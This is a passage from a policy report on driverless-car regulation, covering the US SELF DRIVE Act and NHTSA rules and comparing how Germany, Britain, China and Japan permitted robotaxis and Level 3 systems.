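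The maker would certify that it had a safety case and give it to NHTSA if asked, but the agency would not approve it before the cars went on the road. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected to an earlier draft because companies would not have to submit their safety cases routinely. NHTSA might not see a weak safety case until after a crash. Defenders can reply that the American system has always worked this way, and that a safety case on file would be more than the law requires now.

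The second part is a national data repository. Companies would report every crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, required a tow or involved hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, if the system had been driving at any point in the previous 30 seconds. They would also report their systems' mileage every three months. Outsiders could then calculate a crash rate for Tesla or Zoox, as they can for Waymo, but the mileage requirement would end after five years. The repository would not record a car that blocks a fire station or passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked for data on such stoppages.

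The bill's third part, preemption, would bar states and cities from prohibiting "in whole or in part" the sale or introduction of a system that had a safety case, and from requiring their own crash reports. States would still control traffic laws, insurance, vehicle registration and "congestion management", and people could still sue under ordinary liability law.

Those exceptions might undo much of the rule. New York could defend its requirement for a hand on the wheel as a traffic law, and Washington could defend a cap on robotaxis as a way to manage congestion. A compulsory human monitor looks more like a partial ban, but Minneapolis could argue that it was regulating how a taxi operates, not whether anyone may sell the car. Courts would have to settle these disputes, so the act might lead to years of lawsuits before it opened any city now closed to self-driving cars.

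A subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 12 to 11 on February 10 to advance the bill. Debbie Dingell, the Michigan Democrat who had helped write it, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no, although she still expected the parties to agree eventually. Opponents objected to the preemption clause and thought the reporting requirements were too weak. The other 11 vehicle safety bills on the agenda passed by voice vote, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*.

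Driverless lorries, which had helped to defeat the 2017 effort, fared better. In May the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for a $580 billion highway bill that included a federal framework for them. According to Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, the framework would require a safety case showing that a lorry drives at least as safely as a human. It would also keep a person on board when the load was hazardous or the passengers were mainly children, require remote staff to be in the United States, and pay for drivers' retraining. The bill also included five years of road funding, so the margin overstates members' support for driverless lorries. But the vote suggests that a bill can attract Democrats when it offers something to workers.

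The article by Peters and colleagues describes a committee vote, despite its title, and the full House never took up the highway bill. In *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, Davis (2026) thought the House was unlikely to do so in the fewer than 20 working days left after the November elections, in which Democrats won control of the chamber. Congress had already postponed the deadline for renewing highway programmes to December 11 (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*). In early December the SELF DRIVE Act was not law, and it will lapse if Congress has not passed it when the session ends in January. Its supporters would then have to start again in a House led by the Democrats, who voted against it.

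### Cars without pedals

NHTSA can change some of the rules without Congress. Federal standards require a foot control for the brakes, for example, which a car that nobody drives doesn't need. In June 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation (Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). The following month the head of NHTSA said the agency would "absolutely" consider doing the same for steering wheels (Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026)).

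A proposal has no legal force, and a maker still needs an exemption, until the agency has considered public comments and issued a final rule. The exemption requirement matters a great deal to Zoox and to Tesla's plans for the Cybercab, a two-seater designed without a steering wheel or pedals, but it hardly affects Waymo, whose cars have kept both.

Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency is also working on requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road. These would be harder to write than a rule about brake pedals, because an inspector can see whether a car has a pedal, but a test of whether it responds properly to a fire engine must cover many kinds of street and many ways of responding. In July, Kevin Mullin, a congressman from the San Francisco area, introduced a bill that would set national standards for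 keeping the cars out of emergency crews' way. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reported that San Francisco's leaders supported it. A federal rule would give the city more protection than it had under state law.

### Growth without a federal law

The industry has told Congress for years that it needs one national rule instead of a patchwork of state rules. Yet Waymo expanded from one metropolitan area in 2020 to 15 cities in 2026 without one. The Eno Center cautiously concludes that the lack of legislation is "not entirely prohibitive" of growth. A company whose cars had steering wheels had enough permissive states to work in for a decade.

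The federal rules delayed Zoox, which carried passengers free for months before it could charge them. They may also have influenced car design, an effect that a count of cities would not show. A company that expects to wait years for an exemption has a reason to convert an existing model, as Waymo did with its Jaguars, even if a purpose-built vehicle would be cheaper to run.

State and local refusals have become more important as the cars have improved. In 2018 New York's law made almost no difference to its residents, because no company could have run a driverless taxi in Manhattan. By 2026 Waymo had tested in New York, Washington, Boston and Minneapolis, whose metropolitan areas had about 35 million people, a tenth of the country. Washington is the clearest case of a service held back by lack of permission. Its winters are fairly mild, Waymo had named a launch year, and the company was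 already operating driverless cars in other large cities. In the three colder cities, a service might have had to stop whenever it snowed, even if the law had changed.

Even in Washington, opening the streets might have added few rides to the national total at first. If Waymo was short of cars, it would have had to take them from cities such as Houston or Atlanta, and Washington's new rides would have been lost elsewhere. Refusals will prevent more rides once Waymo can build cars faster than the cities that allow them can use them.

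## How Europe, China and Japan gave permission, 2017 to 2026

Germany, Japan and Britain passed national laws on self-driving cars while the US Congress failed to pass one. China let its cities issue permits, and several now have driverless taxis. Germany has allowed cars without drivers since 2021, but in October 2026 no European city had a fully driverless passenger service, according to the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

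### The treaty that required a driver

European governments first had to deal with the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968). The treaty, agreed in Vienna, took effect in 1977 and sets common traffic rules so that people can drive across borders. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. The older Geneva Convention, which binds the United States and Japan, has a similar rule.

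Lawyers disagreed about what the rule meant for automated cars. Smith (2020) set out the competing interpretations in *New Technologies and Old Treaties*. Under the strictest interpretation, only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate counts as a driver, so at least some automated cars have no driver. A looser interpretation might accept someone who can stop the car from a control room.

By 2013 the rule was raising doubts even about driver assistance, as GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013) records. A United Nations working party approved a change in March 2014, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Report of the 68th session of the Working Party* (2014), and it took effect in 2016. A car still needed a driver, but according to CLEPA's *Vienna Conventions from 1968 are still at the core of automated driving*, an article from the European parts makers' association,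 it could now take over driving tasks if its systems met United Nations vehicle regulations or if the driver could override them or switch them off.

A second amendment, Article 34 bis, dealt with cars that have no driver. The UK government's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021) reproduces the amendment's definition of an automated driving system as hardware and software that performs all the real-time work of driving "on a sustained basis". While such a system is driving, the treaty treats the car as if it had a driver, which a United Nations memorandum describes as "deeming" the requirement satisfied. The system must comply with the technical rules and traffic laws of the country it is in, and the exception applies only there, so approval in Germany does not give a car the right to drive itself in France. The amendment took effect in July 2022.

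The treaties were at most a weak obstacle for a government that wanted to allow driverless cars. Germany passed its law a year before Article 34 bis of the Vienna Convention took effect, and Japan allowed driverless services while the Geneva Convention still had its original rule.

### Germany's two acts

Germany's first act, in June 2017, allowed what is now called Level 3. Under the act, a person who switches on the automated system legally remains the driver, even while the system steers. That person may look away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over without delay, either when the system prompts them or when it is obvious that the system can no longer handle the driving. The car must record when the person had control and when the system did, so that a court can check.

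Germany's 2017 act hardly changed who pays for crashes. The keeper of a car, usually its owner, is still liable regardless of fault, and the keeper's compulsory insurance pays. The act doubled the maximum liability for crashes involving automated driving, to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage. The insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

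The second act, in July 2021, allowed cars with no driver at all. An operator needs three approvals:

1. The federal vehicle authority must approve the car, after checking that it can obey traffic law and stop safely by itself.
2. The authority responsible under state law must approve the area where it will run.
3. The registration office must then register the car for that use.

The operator must also appoint a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the car off remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. If a lorry is unloading in the only lane, beside a solid white line, the car cannot pass without breaking a traffic rule. It stops, proposes a way round and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. If the supervisor agrees, the car carries out the manoeuvre itself. Waymo's remote assistance staff do similar work, but German law defines the job, and a 2022 regulation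 requires technical qualifications for it.

The supervisor is not the car's driver and does not have to watch it constantly. A supervisor who makes a careless mistake can be liable, and the keeper's insurance must also cover that liability. An injured pedestrian can therefore claim from the same insurer as after an ordinary crash.

### Why so few cars used the German permission

The 2017 act set out what drivers could do, but carmakers still had no way to get a Level 3 system approved. Under a 1958 agreement, countries that apply a United Nations vehicle regulation accept one another's approvals under it, but no such regulation for Level 3 existed until January 2021. The lack of one may therefore have held back Audi's finished product.

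The new rule, Regulation 157, covered lane-keeping on motorways at up to 60 km/h. When the car signals the driver to take over, it must normally give them at least ten seconds to respond before it begins to stop by itself. In ten seconds the car travels about 170 metres at 60 km/h and about 360 metres at 130 km/h, and it must drive safely for that whole distance. Higher speeds therefore require longer-range sensors and software that can predict more.

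Mercedes got approval for Drive Pilot in December 2021 and started selling it the following May. The United Nations raised the speed limit for such systems to 130 km/h from January 2023, which was faster than Drive Pilot could go. Mercedes got approval for a faster version nearly two years later, but it reached only 95 km/h, in the right-hand lane.

Drive Pilot cost nearly €6,000. It let drivers watch a film in a traffic jam but not sleep, and it handed back control when the road or the weather changed. Cheaper Level 2 systems worked at higher speeds and on many more roads, though drivers had to keep watching the road. These differences help explain the weak demand that led Mercedes to leave Drive Pilot out of its revised saloon.

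The 2021 act produced even less. In November 2022 the federal authority approved a system from Mercedes and the parts maker Bosch that parks empty cars in one garage at Stuttgart airport. Volkswagen tested self-driving vans in Hamburg with safety drivers. The European Union also created a type approval for fully automated vehicles in 2022, at first limited to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, but that limit cannot explain why there were no robotaxis at all.

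German companies apparently had no car ready to operate under the permission. Waymo did, but it stayed out of Germany. The need for approval from both federal and state authorities may have deterred it, but it also had many American cities still to enter, and when it went abroad it chose London and Tokyo.

### What the British act requires

Britain took longer to prepare. Its law commissions held three consultations and more than 350 meetings before making 75 recommendations in 2022, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024). Parliament passed the resulting act in May 2024.

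The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles intended to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because a few dangerous drivers raise the average crash rate. A car only 10 per cent safer than average could therefore fail to meet it.

The standard will be hard to check against crash records because nobody knows how many miles careful drivers drive. Regulators will probably have to rely heavily on tests and safety cases. A developer could use these to show, for example, how its car approaches a school when children are on the pavement. The government will judge each system for particular places and conditions, so it could approve a car only for motorways in daylight.

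Every approved car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how the car drives. The company will usually be the carmaker or the software developer, and must have enough money to meet its obligations. If the car breaks a traffic law, the government can fine the company, order it to correct the fault or suspend the approval. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime, which could apply in a case like Cruise's. When nobody in the car is responsible for it, a licensed operator must also watch for problems and deal with them.

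The act treats people in the car differently depending on whether they might have to drive:

- **A user-in-charge** sits in the driving seat of a car that can drive itself for part of a journey. While it does so, this person cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives, but still has to arrange insurance, see that children wear seat belts and stay fit to take over. Sleeping and using a mobile phone remain forbidden.
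- **A robotaxi passenger** has no responsibility for how the car behaves.

The UK Parliament limited the first immunity. If the car signals the user-in-charge to take over and allows enough time, they become responsible for the driving when that time runs out.

Under an older law, the UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the car's insurer must compensate anyone injured in an accident that the car causes, even partly, while driving itself. If a robotaxi hits a cyclist whose injuries are valued at £90,000, and a court finds the cyclist one third to blame, the insurer pays £60,000. It can then claim that sum from the software developer if the developer was legally at fault.

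The cyclist does not have to prove that the software was defective. In America, proving that can cost more than a claim is worth. The British insurer still faces that cost when it tries to recover its money, but it can spread the cost over many claims, and the cyclist has already been paid. The law leaves room for argument over what it means for a car to "cause" an accident when it drove as well as anyone could have.

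Most of this had not taken effect by late 2026. The government intends to bring the full act into force in the second half of 2027.

### London in late 2026

In June 2025 the government decided to allow small driverless passenger services before the rest of the act was ready. The minister responsible announced the final regulations in April 2026 (Lightwood 2026, *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*), having widened them after consultation to let operators share more information with emergency services. The scheme opened on May 15.

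The UK government's *Automated passenger service permits* (2026) describes the permit process. One national agency decides whether the car can drive itself safely, and another issues the permit. A service like a taxi also needs consent from the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London (TfL). The authority has six weeks to answer a formal request, and if it doesn't reply, it is treated as having consented. If it refuses and gives written reasons, the application ends, and there is no specific right of appeal.

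Uber and the British developer Wayve began selling rides in London on September 3, when no company had a permit. Every car had a licensed driver in the front seat, ready to take over. This was therefore not yet a robotaxi service in the sense used here, although Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) called it the city's first self-driving taxi service. TfL had approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial, according to *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026). Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, counted 12 cars at the launch, on an app with 45,000 other drivers.

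Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, says Uber and Wayve's cars have drivers for legal rather than technical reasons, because TfL licensed them as ordinary private hire vehicles, which must have a driver. But Uber and Wayve chose that licence more than three months after the driverless scheme opened. Popa also reports that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of that scheme.

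The British government had promised robotaxis by spring 2026, and anonymous sources told the *Financial Times* that Transport for London (TfL) had caused the delay by not publishing guidance on when it would consent. Kersley, however, found that disputes inside TfL and the limits of the technology both contributed to the delay.

TfL cannot block a formal application by ignoring it, but the lack of guidance could discourage companies from applying, because they have to negotiate any changes before applying and a refusal ends the process. In October the London Assembly complained that TfL had given no date for the guidance. The Assembly's transport committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would apply in London, and it had heard about cars that hesitated or made unexpected manoeuvres.

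Other companies were further from carrying passengers. In June the Greater London Authority (2026) reported that Waymo was testing 100 cars in London, with drivers but no passengers. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, started road tests in July, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026). EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reports that Uber and Wayve's rides still had drivers at the start of November, and that the London Assembly's committee wanted Transport for London (TfL) to have the power to issue permits and limit fleets.

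The law is a more plausible obstacle for Waymo than for Wayve, because Waymo already runs driverless cars in 15 American cities and Wayve has no comparable record. But Waymo had only begun testing in London that year, so the law had not delayed a finished service there for long.

### China's permits, city by city

China started with local permits instead of a national law. Rules that three ministries issued in 2018 let local governments choose test roads and approve companies. A company typically gets permission in stages, first to run cars with a safety driver behind the wheel, then with that person in the passenger seat, and finally with no safety driver in the car. The permits often specify how many cars may run and in which districts, so a city can expand a service gradually or stop it quickly.

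In August 2022 Wuhan and Chongqing gave Baidu the first Chinese permits to charge for rides in cars with nobody from the company inside. Each city began with five cars, and Wuhan's ran only in the daytime, within 13 square kilometres. By mid-2024 Baidu had about 400 cars in Wuhan. The company's service, Apollo Go, gave 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, roughly 240,000 a week.

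China's national guidelines from December 2023 require at least one remote operator for every three driverless taxis. A fleet of 400 cars therefore needs more than 130 operators on duty, whereas at Waymo's ratio of one to 43 it would need about ten. The rule makes Chinese robotaxis more expensive to run, but gives passengers a better chance of reaching someone when many cars stop at once.

Wuhan's taxi drivers protested in the summer of 2024. Baidu was subsidizing its fares, and a ride could cost less than half as much as one with a human driver. One taxi company petitioned the city to restrict the robotaxis, complaining that four of its 159 cars were off the road because incomes had fallen. Many people argued online about whether the cars were taking work from those who needed it most. The city did not stop the service. Chinese drivers had no independent union to campaign as the Teamsters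 did, and no elected council like Minneapolis's to pass an ordinance for them.

In March 2025 three students died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance shortly before it crashed. The Chinese government then told carmakers to stop exaggerating what such systems could do. In December it approved China's first two Level 3 models, but only on certain roads, with one limited to 50 km/h and the other to 80 km/h.

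The largest robotaxi failure came on the evening of March 31, 2026, when Baidu's cars in Wuhan lost contact with the company's servers. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), reports that 80 to 100 of them stopped, many on the city's ring roads. Their software had followed its "minimal risk" strategy, which left them standing in moving traffic, and several drivers hit them from behind. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours, and the emergency buttons did not bring help. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu puts the number of cars at 100 or more and notes that police reported no injuries.

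Baidu suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day. China also stopped authorizing robotaxis for several months and resumed in July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). A draft national standard, finished in June, would require a car that loses its connection to handle the situation with its own software instead of relying on remote staff. Baidu's cars reportedly returned to three Wuhan districts on August 3 (凤凰网, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*, 2026).

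Wuhan let the cars keep running through a dispute over jobs, but a technical failure later stopped the service. A fleet of human-driven taxis has no equivalent fault, because a hundred drivers would not all brake at once if they lost their phone signal.

### Japan and the wider United Nations rules

Japan allowed Level 3 in April 2020, and Honda leased out 100 cars with a system for driving in traffic jams the following March. In April 2023, Japan also allowed vehicles with no driver. The operator needs a permit from the prefecture's police commission, which must consult the local mayor. The operator must also appoint someone to monitor the vehicles, usually remotely.

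The first service under that law opened in May 2023 in the small town of Eiheiji. Its seven-seat electric carts followed a guide line buried in a former railway path for about two kilometres, at up to 12 km/h. One cart touched a parked bicycle that October, and the operator suspended the service for several months. Waymo began gathering data in Tokyo in 2025, using cars driven by people.

United Nations working groups have meanwhile drafted broader rules for automated driving systems, including those with no driver. No list of tests could cover everything a car might meet in a city, so the drafts combine tests with a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, and reports on what happens after the cars go into service. Common rules could save a company from proving the same things again in every country, but they would not settle whether a particular city wants the cars.

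### When permission came and when the cars came

| Place and type of car | Legal permission | First public use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Level 3 | June 2017 for drivers, January 2021 for vehicles | May 2022, Mercedes | About 5 years, or 16 months from the later date |
| Germany, driverless | July 2021 | No passenger service by October 2026 | More than 5 years |
| Japan, Level 3 | April 2020 | March 2021, Honda | 11 months |
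| Japan, driverless | April 2023 | May 2023, Eiheiji | Less than 2 months |
| Wuhan, driverless | August 2022 | August 2022, Baidu | None |
| Britain, driverless | May 2026 | None by early November 2026 | Nearly 6 months so far |

Germany, like Texas and Georgia, allowed driverless cars before the technology or the business was ready. Waymo opened in the two states seven or eight years after they gave permission. Germany's early delay with Level 3 was different, because until 2021 a carmaker with a working system could not have got it approved under common rules.

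The short gaps between permission and service are harder to interpret. Wuhan gave its permit specifically to Baidu, which had already tested its cars there, so service was bound to start soon after permission. The gap would have been short whether Baidu had been ready for two years or two weeks. Outsiders can't tell which, because Baidu has not published enough to show how often the staff in its cars had to intervene in the months before the permit. Japan's first service began quickly because it used a cart that followed a guide line at 12 km/h, which avoids most of the difficulties of driving.

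The dates also don't show how much the services differed in size. The table counts Honda's 100 cars and Eiheiji's carts as successes, although neither led to a large service, while Baidu's five cars in Wuhan became hundreds within two years. Besides permitting the cars, Chinese cities opened up new districts and installed roadside equipment, and Baidu was willing to lose money on fares. Germany had a national legal framework, but no company used it to put a robotaxi fleet on the road.

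London could provide a clearer test of whether permission is what holds driverless cars back. Waymo already runs cars elsewhere without anyone at the wheel, and in London it has a fleet and a legal route to a permit. If TfL publishes its guidance and driverless rides begin within a few months, the missing consent was probably the obstacle. If the cars still have safety drivers a year later, the obstacle is more likely to be London's streets or the cost of serving them.
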